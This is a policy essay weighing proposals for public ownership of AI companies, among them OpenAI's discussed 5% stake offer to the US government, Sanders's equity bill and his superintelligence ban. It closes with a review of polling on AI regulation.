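Altman first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. NOTUS reported in early June that Altman had again discussed the idea with senior officials. AI companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to households.

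Trump took up the idea in public that week. Mitchell's *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (2026) reported that a few days later he told a reporter that Americans would become "very rich" and that sharing the gains would make the idea "very popular". TelecomLive's *Trump open to ‘Sovereign Wealth’ fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* reported that the vice president said on a podcast that Trump supported a national fund that could buy stakes in AI companies. Such a fund would spend public money, whereas OpenAI was discussing a gift, so the administration seems not to have settled on one plan. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) listed other options people had suggested to him, including taxes on the industry and government representatives on company boards.

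On 2 July, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the administration 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Other leading companies would give the same percentage to a shared fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary", and the deal would probably need an act of Congress (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*).

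The offer would pay people very little. In the table, each fund is assumed to pay out 5% of its value a year to 340 million people.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its later valuation of $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | About $9 |
| 5% of all the businesses in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | About $103 |
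| 50% of those businesses, as Sanders proposes | $7 trillion | About $1,030 |

Anthropic, by contrast, was not discussing a stake with the administration, according to NOTUS's source, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) relayed a report that Trump's announcement had surprised the company. But in its policy papers, Anthropic had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Roll Call quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Unlike a gift of shares, a tax would not give the government a vote or a financial interest in one company's success. Anthropic was also fighting the Department of War in court at the time, and may have been reluctant to make the administration a shareholder.

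### Control or political protection

A 5% stake would not give the public control of OpenAI. The public's shares could not block a merger if the other shareholders agreed, and they would carry no power to appoint directors, because the charity does that through its special stock. The government already had much more influence as a regulator. When the Financial Times reported the offer, the White House had just asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners.

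That timing supports the view that OpenAI wanted goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Fortune similarly wrote that giving away a small stake before a stock-market listing costs relatively little and could earn a lot of goodwill from a worried public. However, Altman had suggested the idea more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so it cannot be his only motive.

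A small stake could protect a company by changing what officials want. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The sums alone are too small to matter much. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion would lose about $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's federal spending. The incentive would be stronger if millions of voters received a cheque with the president's name on it and expected the payments to grow. Officials who had praised the investment would also be embarrassed if regulators reduced its value.

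Several senators raised this conflict of interest in Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026). Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked whether the government would pass a rule that hurt a company it partly owned. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, worried that companies without a government stake would expect to lose military contracts. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, did not want the government tied to one company if a better one emerged. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was more open to a wealth fund but did not want "big government owning Big Tech".

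The conflict would be greater with a 50% stake than with a 5% stake, because a safety rule could cost the public ten times as much. The Sanders bill addresses this partly by requiring directors to put public goals before profit and by banning bailouts from the fund. A 5% stake would have no such rules unless Congress wrote them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed a 5% stake as "tip money" and told NOTUS that the government should take 50%, as Sanders proposed.

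A gift of 5 per cent of Anthropic would be worth nearly $100 billion at the company's December share price, more than in July, and new public shareholders would bear part of the cost. The White House's December deadlines for AI companies concern safety and do not require a transfer of shares. The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have more Democrats, but he would need enough votes to override a likely veto by a president who prefers voluntary deals.

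### A ban as a public veto

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a more direct way for the public to refuse a technology. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

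A ban avoids several weaknesses of the fund. It would apply to every American developer at once, so no company could gain by waiting while its competitors obeyed. The government would not need to buy or seize shares, and the public would have no dividend at stake. The two bills conflict because a ban on the most valuable future products would probably reduce the value of Sanders's own fund.

But a ban would not decide how companies use the systems that remain legal, or who receives the profits. Congress would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to know when a company had built it. Reason magazine objects that the list of precursor traits would cover AI that people already use. If so, officials in the new department, who would work for the president, would decide which existing products to allow.

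Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The ban would directly threaten Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI. Lawmakers would have to define how much help from an AI system makes research illegal. In early December, Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that Sanders, in a Senate speech, had again called for a pause and a ban.

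### Arguments over public ownership

Critics of public ownership argue that governments run companies badly. American Action Forum expects that AI companies with government directors would choose suppliers for their connections to the White House and use the government's influence to keep out new competitors. The government took a milder kind of ownership when it bought shares in Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, but other chip companies' shares had risen too, so the gain is weak evidence of whether the government was a good owner.

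A company that works closely with the government can also become dangerous to citizens. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, Fortune (2026) reported. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute similarly argued that a government that owns part of these companies also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", in a post quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. An administration that held half the votes in every AI company could find it easier to use their systems for surveillance, and fewer companies would be independent enough to refuse, as Anthropic did.

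DeHaven also rejects the comparison with the funds of Norway and Alaska, because those governments already owned the oil. Supporters of the bill reply that AI companies used books, code and conversations that other people created. That is a good argument for some payment to the public, but it does not determine the amount. Chips, electricity and researchers also contributed to the models, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's value came from its training data.

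The security researcher Bruce Schneier has argued for a different approach, called public AI, in which governments or other public bodies build their own models and make them widely available. This would give citizens an alternative to private systems without anyone taking over a company. Switzerland's public universities released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025, with its training data and methods open to inspection. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but a public model can serve schools and government offices without being the best, so this is a cheap way to reduce dependence on private companies. It would do less to restrain a company whose model was far more capable.

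The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that the largest technology companies control much of the AI industry without owning it, through cloud computing, research partnerships and minority investments. This is a problem for every plan based on shares, because a start-up that relies on one company's data centres may have to do what that company wants, whoever owns the start-up's shares. Public ownership of OpenAI alone would leave a good deal of power with its suppliers. The Sanders bill answers this objection better than most proposals because it also covers chips and data centres, but its wide scope would give far more companies a reason to fight it.

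### What surveys show

Surveys show that many Americans are worried about AI. According to NOTUS, 55% told Quinnipiac in 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Traders Union's *Trump signals possible public stake talks with U.S. AI companies*, 50% feared that AI could threaten employment in their household. Neither question was about who should own or control the companies, and a worried person might want a dividend, a ban or better job training.

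Survey questions about regulation come closer to the issue of control. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 and asked them to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 about AI that surpasses humans.

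| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or will go too far | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% keep the rules, 9% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |

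Support for rules is too large and consistent to be an accident of wording, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Gallup asked about "safety", which few people oppose, and named slower progress as the only downside, without mentioning higher prices, lost investment or a Chinese lead. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing, so it does not measure support for the Sanders and Casar bill.

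*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) gives a clearer example of the effect of wording. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss surveyed about 2,400 Americans on a pause on some AI research, using more neutral terms than the pollster YouGov had used shortly before. They estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, compared with 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% against in YouGov's versions. Supporters led by 26 points rather than 35 to 42, but still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

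Words about ownership are even more politically charged. In an August 2025 Gallup poll of about 1,100 Americans, 81% had a positive view of "free enterprise" and 54% of "capitalism", although the two terms describe much the same system. Positive views were less common for "socialism" (39%) and "big business" (37%). A pollster could probably get very different answers about the Sanders bill by calling it "a public share in AI profits", "government ownership of AI companies" or "a tax on big business".

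Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed more than 3,000 adults in autumn 2017 about a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48% supported it. About 80% of those supporters wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves. This preference helps explain why politicians in both parties like the idea of a dividend from AI companies. The survey is old, though, and did not mention that such a tax might reduce the value of respondents' pensions.

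Trust is the hardest problem for a public stake. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. The gap is too small to show that people trust one more than the other. Many people who want stricter rules evidently also doubt the government that would enforce them, so support for regulation cannot be counted as support for state ownership. A pollster asking fairly about the Sanders bill would tell people that the president nominates the commissioners, that the first payments might be far below $1,000, and that the current owners would receive nothing for their shares.
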